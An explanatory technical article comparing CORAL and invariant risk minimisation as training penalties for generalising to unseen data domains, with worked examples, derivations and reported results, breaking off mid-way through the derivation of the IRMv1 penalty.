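# CORAL and Invariant Risk Minimisation: two penalties for generalising to unseen domains

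## What problem are CORAL and IRM meant to solve?

CORAL (correlation alignment) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) are two methods for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also predicts well on data from a source it has not seen. Sources such as hospitals, cameras and countries differ in ways that have little to do with the task, and a model can learn to rely on those differences. Both methods add a penalty to the ordinary training objective. CORAL penalises differences between sources in the means and covariances of the model's features. IRM penalises features for which no single prediction rule is best in every source.

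*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IRM, illustrates the problem with an image model trained to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows are in green pasture and most camels are in desert, so the model can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

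In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". They also trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified about 19% of animal pictures from the cameras used in training and about 41% from cameras at new locations.

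The remedy that Arjovsky and colleagues propose starts by keeping data from different places separate. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those photographed in another. If the two collections are mixed, they show only that green goes with cows. Keeping them apart also reveals that the strength of this link varies from place to place, while the look of a cow does not, which is evidence that the background is not to be trusted.

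### The basic terms

A *domain* is one source of data with its own distribution over inputs X and labels Y, such as the photographs from one of the two countries. Papers on IRM use the term "environment" instead. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives formal book reviews and informal tweets as an example of two environments for one text-classification task.

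*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training. It minimises the average loss over the pooled data, where the loss scores how wrong each prediction is. If the two countries contribute equally many cows, 85% of the pooled cows stand on grass, and nothing in the ERM objective discourages a model from using the grass to recognise cows.

A model can be split into a *representation* and a *classifier*. The representation Φ(x) is the set of features the model computes from an input x before its last layer, and the classifier w is the last layer, which turns those features into a prediction. For a photograph, Φ might produce one number for how green the background is and another for how cow-like the outline is, and w would set the weight of each number. The IRM literature uses "classifier" for the last layer even when it predicts a quantity rather than a class.

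A *spurious feature* is one whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain, as greenness does here. It may still predict the label very well in all of the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues list negation words and markers of dialect among the shortcuts that models use in text. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, describe a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand and performed unevenly across them. Room lighting varied between the clinics. If staff at one clinic tend to leave the light on for patients who see badly, the brightness of the photograph correlates with the disease there, but it need not do so elsewhere.

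CORAL uses the *covariance matrix* of a representation, a square table with a row and a column for each feature. The entry for features i and j is the average of (Φᵢ − μᵢ)(Φⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the features' means. It is positive when the two features tend to be high together, and the diagonal holds each feature's variance. In *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016) give the example of Western films, where most people wear hats, so a feature that responds to heads and one that responds to hats may well have a positive covariance.

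### How domains can differ

*Label shift* is a change between domains in how common each label is, as when one wildlife camera photographs mostly coyotes and another mostly bobcats. Beery and colleagues found that every camera location had its own peculiar mix of species. (The overall mix at old and new locations was similar, though, so label shift probably does not explain the drop in accuracy that they measured.)

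*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces two further terms to sort the datasets used to test these methods. *Diversity shift* means that some inputs or styles appear only in training or only at test time, as when a model trains on photographs and cartoons and then has to classify sketches. *Correlation shift* means that the relationship between a feature and the label changes between training and testing. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, the colour that goes with one label during training goes with the other at test time.

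The formal definitions of diversity shift and correlation shift are narrower than the names suggest. Both cover only features that do not determine the label. A feature value z occurs with probability p(z) in the training domain and q(z) in the test domain. Diversity shift comes from values that occur in only one domain, so that p(z)·q(z) = 0. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both domains but have p(y | z) ≠ q(y | z) for some label y. A change in how often a value occurs counts towards neither if the value still occurs in both domains and its relation to the label stays the same. Label shift is also excluded, because Ye and colleagues assume that each label is equally frequent in both domains, which they note can be achieved by reweighting the examples.

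*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses a broader definition of diversity shift, treating it as a generalisation of covariate shift, an older term for any change in the inputs that doesn't change how a given input is labelled. Under this definition, a change in how often existing inputs appear would also count. The broader definition is more useful for CORAL, because its penalty responds to changes in frequency as well as to entirely new inputs.

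### Adaptation and generalisation

CORAL and IRM come from two different research problems, and what separates the problems is the data available during training.

In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, the learner has labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain, where the model will be used. For example, a team that wants to detect pedestrians with a new camera may have plenty of footage from that camera but nobody to annotate it. In *domain generalisation*, the learner has labelled data from several domains but no data from the target. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes a case where a model trains on tissue slides from some hospitals and must find tumours in slides from another.

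The second problem is harder. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that, with no data from the test domain, one has to assume that something stays the same across training and test domains, and that this assumption differs between methods. Researchers also differ over what counts as success. Arjovsky and colleagues aim to minimise the loss in the worst domain that could arise, while Koh and colleagues describe the usual aim in domain generalisation as a low average error over the test domains.

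CORAL began as an adaptation method. Baochen Sun, Jiashi Feng and Kate Saenko introduced it in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) to transform source features so that their covariance matches the target domain's, and *Deep CORAL* (2016) extended it to training whole neural networks. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trace its later use for domain generalisation to two benchmarks, WILDS and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed. The original method compared a labelled batch with an unlabelled one, but the benchmark versions compare batches from many training domains and penalise differences in feature means as well as covariances.

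In domain adaptation, CORAL aligns the source domain with the target domain, where the model will be used. Domain generalisation provides no data from the target domain, so CORAL can only align the training domains with each other, in the hope that a representation shared by them will also work in the unseen domain.

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM from the start for several labelled domains and an unknown target. Grunenwald and colleagues see this as its main attraction for text, where adaptation methods generally require some prior knowledge of the test distribution. However, IRM needs labels in every training domain. CORAL compares domains using only their inputs, so it could originally work with an unlabelled target.

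### Two kinds of invariance

Each method rests on its own idea of what should stay the same. For CORAL it is the distribution of the features. With subscripts for domains 1 and 2, the ideal is

P₁(Φ(X)) = P₂(Φ(X)).

Under this condition, someone who saw only the features could not tell which domain they came from. CORAL tests only part of the condition, whether the means and covariances match, and two distributions can share both and still differ in shape.

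For IRM it is the relation between the features and the label:

E₁[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E₂[Y | Φ(X) = h], for every feature value h that occurs in both domains.

In words, inputs with the same features have the same average label in every domain. If Y is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, that average is the probability of a cow given the features. Under the usual losses (squared error and cross-entropy), the best possible prediction from h is this average, so the condition requires a single classifier on h to be optimal in every domain. A model whose classifier meets this requirement is called an *invariant predictor*. IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, uses the gradient of each domain's loss to detect departures from optimality.

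A useless representation can satisfy both conditions. If Φ assigns the same value to every photograph, its distribution is the same in every domain, and the average label given that value is the share of cows, which may also be the same in every domain. Because neither penalty is enough on its own, both methods minimise the prediction loss plus λ times the penalty, where the *penalty weight* λ sets how much the penalty counts.

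A representation can meet one of these conditions without coming close to meeting the other, even though the two sound similar.

In the two-country example, suppose cows and camels are equally common in both countries. In the first, 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on green ground; in the second, 90% of cows and 10% of camels do. Half of all photographs are then green in each country. A representation that records only whether the background is green has the same distribution in both, so it meets CORAL's condition perfectly, and matching the features does nothing to remove the shortcut. The representation fails IRM's condition because a green photograph shows a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% of the time in the second.

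Matching can also do harm. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those in the upper half have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those in the lower half have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either domain. A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes the two distributions identical, both spread evenly from 0 to 1. But the inputs with label 1 are now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier that is right at some point in one domain is therefore wrong at that point in the other, so a classifier with no errors in the source gets everything wrong in the target.

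A feature can also meet IRM's condition without having the same distribution in every domain. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y equals X₁ plus random noise with mean zero. The variance of X₁ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ itself in both domains, so X₁ meets IRM's condition, and it is the feature a model should keep. CORAL still penalises it because its variance differs between the domains. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that methods that match feature distributions sometimes enforce "the wrong type of invariance".

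Label shift brings out the same conflict. Suppose that the outline of the animal settles beyond doubt whether it is a cow, and that cows make up half of one domain and 90% of the other. The relation between outline and label is the same in both, but the distribution of outlines cannot be, because there are more cows in the second. If a representation nevertheless has equal distributions in the two domains, the model must predict "cow" equally often in both. A model that is right throughout the first domain therefore says "cow" for only half of the second, and it gets at least 40% of that domain wrong. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who use these proportions, put the best attainable accuracy at 20%, but the argument as they give it allows up to 60%.)

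IRM's condition holds in that case only because the outline identifies the species with certainty. Suppose instead that a blurry "cow-like" feature is present in 80% of cows and 20% of camels in every domain. An animal with the feature is a cow 80% of the time if cows make up half of the animals, but about 97% of the time if they make up 90%. The feature now fails both conditions, though the cows and camels themselves haven't changed. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore say that where the label causes the input, as the species determines the outline, IRM can find stable relations provided that the class proportions stay the same across domains.

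## How does CORAL align features across domains?

Linear CORAL, the original version, uses features from a fixed extractor. It transforms the source features so that their covariance matches that of the target features, and an ordinary classifier then trains on the transformed features with the source labels.

### Linear CORAL: whitening and re-colouring

Let C_S and C_T be the covariance matrices of the source and target features, and write each example as a row of numbers. Multiplying every source row by a matrix A changes the source covariance to AᵀC_SA. Sun and colleagues look for the A that minimises

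‖AᵀC_SA − C_T‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, the minimum is zero, and one solution is

A = C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2).

The first factor *whitens* the source by removing all correlations and giving every feature a variance of 1. The second *re-colours* the whitened data with the target's variances and correlations.

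Take two features. In the source they are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1, so C_S = diag(4, 1). In the target both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, so C_T = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The entries of C_S − C_T are 3, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, and their squares add up to 9.5. The CORAL loss divides this by 4d², where d is the number of features, which gives 9.5/16 ≈ 0.59 before alignment. Linear CORAL then takes three steps:

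1. Whiten the source. C_S^(−1/2) is diag(0.5, 1), so this step halves the first feature and leaves the second alone.
2. Re-colour the result. C_T^(1/2) is [[0.966, 0.259], [0.259, 0.966]], the symmetric matrix whose square is C_T.
3. Train a classifier on the transformed source features, and apply it to the target features as they are.

Whitening moves a source example at (2, 1) to (1, 1), and re-colouring then moves it to (1.22, 1.22). An example at (2, −1) moves to (1, −1) and then to (0.71, −0.71). Re-colouring stretches the data where the two features have the same sign and shrinks it where they have opposite signs, which produces the positive covariance of the target. The transformed source has exactly the covariance C_T, so the loss is zero.

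(Readers who look up the 2016 chapter will find a negative exponent on the target factor in its main theorem. The last line of the proof has the positive exponent, as does the theorem in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*. With the negative one, the example would end up with a covariance of −0.67 between the features instead of 0.5.)

The solution is not unique, because rotating or reflecting whitened data leaves their covariance unchanged. One could therefore do either between the first two steps and still match C_T perfectly. For example, one could reverse the sign of every feature, but a classifier trained on the result could then swap the target classes. Linear CORAL avoids this by adding no rotation or reflection. That choice makes sense if each feature means roughly the same thing in both domains, which cannot be confirmed from the covariances alone.

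The matrix C_S^(−1/2) does not exist when there are fewer source images than features, because some features are then exact linear combinations of others. One case that Sun and colleagues timed had 795 source images and 4,096 features. Their exact solution uses a pseudo-inverse and reproduces only the strongest directions of the target covariance, up to the rank of the source covariance. In practice, they recommend adding a constant ε to the diagonal of both covariance matrices (the papers call it λ, which here stands for the penalty weight). The method then fits in four lines of MATLAB and takes less than a minute on a laptop.

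CORAL uses ε = 1 by default, which makes the alignment approximate. In the two-feature example, the loss falls from 0.59 to about 0.03 instead of zero. On two image-recognition tasks, accuracy hardly changed as ε varied between 0 and 1, but later work on other data found that results were much more sensitive to ε.

Sun and colleagues first scale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 in each domain. In the example, this step alone would remove the difference in variance but leave the difference in correlation, giving a loss of 0.5/16 ≈ 0.03. Whitening both domains would also make their covariance matrices equal if those matrices had full rank, but Sun and colleagues argue that it fails in practice because the source and target data probably occupy different subspaces of the feature space. They also found that moving the source towards the target worked better than the reverse. They suggest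 that this may be because the classifier then learns from both the source labels and the structure of the target data.

### Deep CORAL: the comparison as a penalty

Linear CORAL cannot change how the features arise from the input. In *Deep CORAL*, Sun and Saenko train the whole network to minimise the classification loss on the source plus λ times

‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²),

with both covariance matrices estimated from the current batch. The penalty can act on several layers at once, each with its own λ, but their experiments apply it only to the last one.

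The gradient shows what the penalty does to an individual example. For a source example with features xᵢ, in a batch of n_S source examples with mean x̄, it is

(C_S − C_T)(xᵢ − x̄) / (d²(n_S − 1)).

The gradient for a target example has the same form with the opposite sign, and uses the target mean and batch size. In the two-feature example, a source example at (2, 0) from its mean has a gradient proportional to (6, −1). Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the first feature strongly towards the mean and raises the second a little. This lowers the excess variance and adds some positive correlation. A target example at (1, 1) from its mean moves in the direction (2.5, −0.5), which spreads out the first feature. Both domains therefore shift towards each other, whereas linear CORAL moves only the source, but they cannot shift independently because the network applies the same weights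 to both.

The classification loss discourages the model from giving every input the same features, which would make the representation useless. If the features were all the same, every xᵢ − x̄ would be zero, and so would the penalty and its gradient. Training on the penalty alone would therefore leave that representation unchanged.

The scale of the features causes a milder version of the problem. Multiplying all features by a number c multiplies the covariances by c² and the loss by c⁴. Halving every feature in the example cuts the loss from 0.59 to 0.04, even though the source still has four times the target's variance in the first feature. Sun and Saenko apply the penalty to the class scores, where shrinking has a drawback because smaller scores mean less confident predictions. But when the penalty acts on an earlier layer, the last layer can compensate for smaller features with larger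 weights. A low CORAL loss is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless one also knows the scale of the features, and a value of λ that suits one network may be useless for another.

Sun and Saenko set λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. In one run, with Amazon product photographs as the source and webcam pictures as the target, the CORAL loss was tiny at first because the last layer started with very small random weights, and it rose as the network learned. When they set λ to zero in the same task, the difference between the covariances grew at least 100 times larger. In this task, the penalty limited a gap that training itself created.

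### What the covariance comparison leaves out

CORAL is closely related to *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a family of distances between distributions. MMD maps each example x to a longer list of features φ(x) and compares the averages of φ in the two domains. A kernel k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y) specifies the list without writing it out. The papers on CORAL compare it to MMD with the degree-2 polynomial kernel

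k(x, y) = (1 + x·y)² = 1 + 2(x·y) + (x·y)².

For this kernel, φ(x) contains a constant, the original features times √2, and the products of all pairs of features. The squared distance is therefore

MMD² = 2‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + ‖M_S − M_T‖²,

where μ is the mean and M is the matrix of average products of features. If both means are zero, M is the covariance matrix and MMD² is exactly 4d² times the CORAL loss, or 9.5 in the example.

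The two measures can differ when the means take other values. Covariances subtract the mean, so if the features of one domain equal those of the other plus a nonzero constant, the original CORAL loss is zero while MMD² is positive. CORAL and deep domain confusion (DDC), an earlier method that matches only means, each miss differences that the other detects, so Sun and Saenko's description of their method as more powerful than DDC is too one-sided.

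### From one target to several training domains

The versions of CORAL for domain generalisation close this gap by adding the means to the penalty. A public implementation, the file *algorithms/deepCORAL.py*, compares two batches of features by

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/d + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²/d².

The covariance part is four times the loss in *Deep CORAL*, but a smaller λ cancels this difference. For the two domains in the example, the covariance part is 9.5/4 ≈ 2.4. If their means also differed by 1 in one feature, the first term would add 0.5.

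With more than two training domains, the multi-domain penalty is the average of this quantity over all pairs. Suppose a third domain has two uncorrelated features with variance 1, and all means are zero. The first domain, with covariance diag(4, 1), is then 2.375 from the second and 2.25 from the third, while the second and third are only 0.125 apart. The average is about 1.58. Nearly all of it comes from the two pairs that include the first domain, so the penalty mainly reduces the difference between that domain and the others.

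The prediction loss now covers all the training domains, and none of them is a fixed reference. The alignment may carry over to an unseen domain if it differs from the training domains in the same way that they differ from each other. For example, if lighting varies between all the cameras, a network that has learned to suppress that variation may also suppress it for a new camera. If the unseen domain differs in some new way, there is no reason to expect the penalty to make its features match those of the training domains.

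With many domains, each covariance matrix is also estimated from very little data. A batch of 96 examples provides 32 per domain if there are three domains but only 16 if there are six, while the number of domain pairs rises from 3 to 15.

### Noisy covariances in small batches

A covariance matrix for d features has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features before its last layer, so CORAL must estimate 131,328 entries, often from a few dozen examples.

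The loss squares the resulting errors, so they do not cancel out. For independent batches, the expected squared difference between two estimated covariance matrices is the true squared difference plus the sampling variance of each estimate. Even two identical domains therefore have a positive expected loss. If their two features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the expected loss is 0.75/(n − 1), where n is the number of examples from each domain. This is about 0.11 with 8 examples and 0.02 with 32. A real difference between domains, with uncorrelated features in one and a correlation of 0.5 in the other, adds only 0.03, as in the normalised example above. The noise also grows with the variance of the features, so training can lower the expected penalty by shrinking the features even when the domains already match.

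Napoli and White (2025), in *Variance Matters*, reduce the noise by changing how batches are drawn. Their method, VaRDASS, uses *stratified sampling*. It sorts each domain's examples into as many groups, or strata, as there are places in a batch. Each batch then takes one random example from every stratum and weights it by the stratum's size. Only the choice within each stratum is random, so the estimates vary less if the members of each stratum are similar.

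Which examples count as similar depends on the penalty. An example with features z contributes (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ to the covariance matrix, where μ is the mean, so for CORAL the clustering groups examples with similar products. Two examples whose features are equally far from the mean in opposite directions make the same contribution and can share a stratum. The clustering also discourages large strata, because a single draw represents every example in a stratum. Napoli and White repeat the clustering every 100 steps because the features change during training.

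They tested the method on four datasets in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, but used it for adaptation, with unlabelled data from the test domain. The datasets cover tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17), whale calls in underwater recordings (Humpbacks), dog breeds against varying backgrounds (Spawrious) and everyday objects in four image styles (Office-Home). They tuned the settings, including the batch size, separately for each sampling method, using validation data from the training domains. The table gives percentage accuracy in the test domain.

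| Dataset | Ordinary training | CORAL, random batches | CORAL, stratified batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 91.6 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Humpbacks | 84.2 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Spawrious | 58.6 | 62.5 | 67.7 |
| Office-Home | 43.6 | 47.3 | 50.7 |

The gain from stratified batches is clear on Spawrious and Office-Home. On Humpbacks it is 3.0 points, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.3, so it could be chance. Two other methods for drawing diverse batches did slightly better on Humpbacks, but they lowered CORAL's accuracy on Office-Home to 44.8% and 42.1%. Stratified batches had no consistent effect on ordinary training, which suggests that the improvement comes through the penalty.

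Oddly, the features of the two domains were no better aligned at the end of training. The final differences were very small with every sampling method, and Napoli and White conclude that less noise makes training more stable. However, training took roughly 3 to 18 times as long as with random batches. The clustering also needs a table of similarities between all pairs of examples, which they expect to be impractical for very large datasets.

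### Results with unlabelled target data

The experiments that follow, like those of Napoli and White, are adaptation experiments, so the conditions are more favourable than in domain generalisation.

In an early test on object recognition, Sun and colleagues applied linear CORAL to Office-Caltech10, which has pictures of ten kinds of object from four sources. They trained a linear classifier on hand-designed image features for each of the 12 ways to choose one source for training and another for testing. CORAL raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 46.7%. The largest gain, from 56.4% to 85.9%, came when they trained on pictures from a digital SLR camera and tested on webcam pictures.

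The advantage was much smaller with features from a neural network. On Office, a dataset with 31 kinds of object and three sources, a network without adaptation averaged 70.1%, linear CORAL 70.4% and Deep CORAL 72.1%. Accuracy between the SLR camera and the webcam was already 95% or more without adaptation, which left little room for improvement. From Amazon to the webcam, Deep CORAL raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.4%. These figures are from 2016, and the network is now long outdated. It was also tested on the same images it had used, without labels, for alignment.

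Sun and colleagues also found that the choice of statistics can greatly affect object detection. Their detector uses a covariance matrix and an average background to filter out uninformative patterns. When trained on SLR camera images and tested on webcam images, it scored 66.5 out of 100 with statistics from the SLR domain, but only 37.7 with statistics from 10,000 images in PASCAL, a general collection of photographs. Both the covariance and the average background changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to covariance alone.

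#### Android malware

A recent test of linear CORAL had much more mixed results. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection*, Islam and Khan (2026) described each app by the permissions it requests, such as access to text messages or the camera. They used the 85 permissions that occur in both of their collections, PerMalDroid (1,168 apps) and NATICUSdroid (29,332 apps). They trained each of five classifiers, all built from decision trees, on the same source apps with and without CORAL. They estimated the target's mean and covariance from 80% of the target apps, without labels, and tested on the other 20%. They repeated this for five different splits.

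The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, without CORAL and then with it, for ε = 0.001.

| Classifier | Trained on PerMalDroid, tested on NATICUSdroid | Trained on NATICUSdroid, tested on PerMalDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.6 → 73.6 | 72.9 → 73.0 |
| XGBoost | 86.9 → 81.6 | 70.7 → 74.2 |
| LightGBM | 84.9 → 82.1 | 69.8 → 74.1 |
| CatBoost | 84.5 → 90.2 | 71.1 → 76.1 |
| Histogram gradient boosting | 83.1 → 87.5 | 69.4 → 74.1 |

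CORAL helped in six of the ten cases, made no real difference in one and hurt in three. The random forest lost 13 points, and it stayed below its baseline at all five values of ε that Islam and Khan tried. CatBoost gained almost 6 points at ε = 0.001 but fell to 58.4% at ε = 1, the default that Sun and colleagues had found harmless for images.

Label shift, which can make alignment harmful, does not explain the losses here, because about half of the apps in each collection are malware. Islam and Khan do not identify the cause, but their other measurements suggest one. The random forest's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious app above a random harmless one, fell only from 0.922 to 0.912, while the share of malware it caught fell from 83% to 54%. It could still distinguish the two kinds of app almost as well as before, but its cut-off between them no longer suited the target.

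The form of the data may have contributed. Each target feature has only two values, for a permission being present or absent. Re-colouring turns the source features into mixtures of many permissions with a wide range of values. A decision tree trained on these mixtures can place a threshold anywhere in that range, and a small change in the transformation may then move the threshold past one of the two target values. This would fit the unstable results. With CORAL, the random forest's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7 points across the five splits, compared with 0.5 without it.

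Even where CORAL helped, it recovered only part of the lost performance. CatBoost trained on labelled target apps reached 97.0% on NATICUSdroid and 90.6% on PerMalDroid. One obstacle is that some permissions seem to relate to malware differently in the two collections. A request to read the phone's state mostly pushed predictions towards malware in the model trained on NATICUSdroid, but its effect in the PerMalDroid model depended on the app's other permissions. CORAL cannot correct this difference because it matches covariances without using target labels.

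#### Gamma spectroscopy

Deep CORAL did better in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) trained networks on simulated gamma-ray spectra to identify the isotopes present. Two of their target datasets were real measurements, one from a lanthanum bromide detector and one from a sodium iodide detector, each with 32 possible isotopes and one isotope per spectrum. The third came from a different simulator, with mixtures of up to 14 out of 55 isotopes. They compared seven adaptation methods on five network designs and trained every combination ten times.

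The table shows the results without adaptation and then with Deep CORAL. The figures for the real detectors are accuracies. Those for the simulated target measure how closely the predicted mixture matches the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Lanthanum bromide | Sodium iodide | Simulated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.743 → 0.796 | 0.748 → 0.797 | 0.623 → 0.629 |
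| Convolutional network | 0.800 → 0.937 | 0.818 → 0.895 | 0.635 → 0.619 |
| Transformer, earlier design | 0.775 → 0.853 | 0.761 → 0.877 | 0.630 → 0.641 |
| Transformer, linear embedding | 0.754 → 0.876 | 0.749 → 0.881 | 0.653 → 0.640 |
| Transformer, non-linear embedding | 0.765 → 0.854 | 0.742 → 0.870 | 0.668 → 0.650 |

On the real measurements, Deep CORAL improved all ten results by 5 to 14 percentage points. It was the best of the seven methods for the convolutional network on both detectors. For the other four designs, the best results came from either MMD with a more flexible kernel or adversarial training, which adjusts the features to make it harder for a second network to tell the domains apart.

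On the simulated target, Deep CORAL lowered three of the five scores and raised the other two by about 0.01 or less. There was plenty of room for improvement, since networks trained on labelled target spectra scored between 0.88 and 0.90. Lalor and colleagues suggest that Deep CORAL may not have helped more because the relation between isotopes and spectra differs too much between the simulators, or because estimating the proportions of a mixture is a harder task.

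The best value of λ ranged from about 11 for the convolutional network on sodium iodide to 1.2 billion for the multilayer perceptron on lanthanum bromide. Some variation is expected because the loss depends on the fourth power of the features' scale, and it means that Deep CORAL needs a wide search over λ. That search is harder when the target has no labels for judging the results. Lalor and colleagues hid the labels of the target's training spectra but not those of its validation spectra. If they used the validation labels in their search, the gains are larger than a team without any target labels could expect.

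## How does IRM penalise a classifier that is not optimal in every domain?

The aim of IRM is a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training domain. Let R_e(w∘Φ) be the average loss in domain e when the classifier w acts on the features Φ(x). Arjovsky and colleagues choose Φ and w to

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over the training domains,

subject to the condition that, in each training domain e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower loss than w.

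This is a two-level problem, because each condition contains its own minimisation. Checking a single candidate Φ requires training a classifier to its optimum in every domain. Improving Φ also requires knowing how all of those optimal classifiers would move if Φ changed slightly. Training a neural network takes many thousands of small changes to Φ, so repeating this work at every step would be far too slow.

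*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the condition and solves the problem as a game. Every domain has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of them all. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to lower the loss in its own domain while the others stay fixed. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the points at which no classifier can improve further give exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted, as they are for linear classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues instead turn the condition into a penalty, which leads to IRMv1.

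### A cause, an effect and two domains

The earlier example in which X₁ causes Y also has a second input, X₂, which is an effect of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues develop the penalty on this full version, their Example 1:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The task is to predict Y with small squared error. The table shows the best linear predictor in each domain.

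| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ only | 0.952 X₂ | 0.976 X₂ |
| Both | 0.091 X₁ + 0.909 X₂ | 0.048 X₁ + 0.952 X₂ |

Only the regression on X₁ alone is the same in both domains. When the regression uses both inputs, the best weight on X₂ is σ²/(σ² + 1). This weight rises with σ² because X₁ predicts Y less accurately, while X₂ always differs from Y by noise with variance 1.

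Only the linear predictors Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = 0 satisfy the IRM condition. The first has a summed loss of 10 + 20 = 30 and the second has 20 + 40 = 60, so the solution to the IRM problem is Ŷ = X₁.

ERM minimises the pooled loss and gives a very different predictor. Its weights add up to 1, so it has the form (1 − a)X₁ + aX₂. Its error is (1 − a) times the noise in Y minus a times the noise in X₂. The loss is therefore (1 − a)²σ² + a² in each domain, and the sum over both domains is 30(1 − a)² + 2a². This sum is smallest at a = 30/32 = 0.9375, where the loss is 0.92 in one domain, 0.96 in the other and 1.875 in total.

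That is far better than Ŷ = X₁ in both training domains, so the case for IRM depends on what may happen in other domains. Arjovsky and colleagues want to allow for changes such as a new domain in which X₂ is fixed at 10⁶. The ERM predictor would then be off by more than 900,000, while Ŷ = X₁ would be unaffected. Changing only σ² does much less harm to the ERM predictor. If X₂ still equals Y plus noise with variance 1, the ERM predictor remains more accurate than Ŷ = X₁ unless σ² falls below about 0.88.

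### From the condition to a smooth penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty D(w, Φ, e), which should be zero when w is optimal in domain e and grow as w gets worse. The objective becomes

Σ [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)].

For squared error and a linear classifier, there is a formula for the best classifier in each domain:

w_e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY],

with both averages taken over domain e. An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w_e, but it turns out to be a bad one. To see why, take the representation Φ = (X₁, cX₂) and the classifier w = (1, 0). The prediction is X₁ whatever the value of c, and setting c to zero removes X₂ from the representation, which is what IRM should achieve.

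In the domain with σ² = 10, the best classifier for any other c is (0.091, 0.909/c). The smaller c is, the larger the weight that makes up for it. The squared distance is 0.83(1 + 1/c²), which is 1.65 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and about 8,300 at c = 0.01, and then drops to zero at c = 0. Training that follows the slope of this penalty would increase c and move away from the right answer. (Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero for very large c. With these numbers it levels off at 0.83, but the slope points the wrong way all the same.)

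The trouble comes from the matrix inverse in the formula for w_e. Multiplying w − w_e by E[ΦΦᵀ] cancels the inverse and gives

D_lin = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

This is still zero exactly when w is optimal. In the example, it equals 100c² in one domain and 400c² in the other. Both are smooth functions of c with their minimum at c = 0.

As with CORAL, rescaling the features can reduce the penalty without making the predictor more invariant. Halving every feature and doubling every weight in w leaves all predictions unchanged but divides D_lin by four, and training could repeat this to drive the penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w and training only Φ. In principle, fixing w rules out no invariant predictors, because a flexible Φ can include any invertible change to the features. If a representation has a common optimal classifier, it can be transformed so that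 the predictions stay the same and the common optimal classifier equals any chosen non-zero vector.

### Why the classifier can be the number 1

One permitted choice is w = (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every feature except the first. Theorem 4 of the paper explains why a single feature is enough in the linear case.

In a linear model, Φ is a matrix, w is a vector, and together they give every input a weight. Let v = Φᵀw be the list of these weights, and let ∇R_e(v) be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to them. Suppose that the loss is convex and differentiable in v. By Theorem 4, v then arises from some Φ with a classifier that is optimal in every domain if and only if

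v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every domain e.

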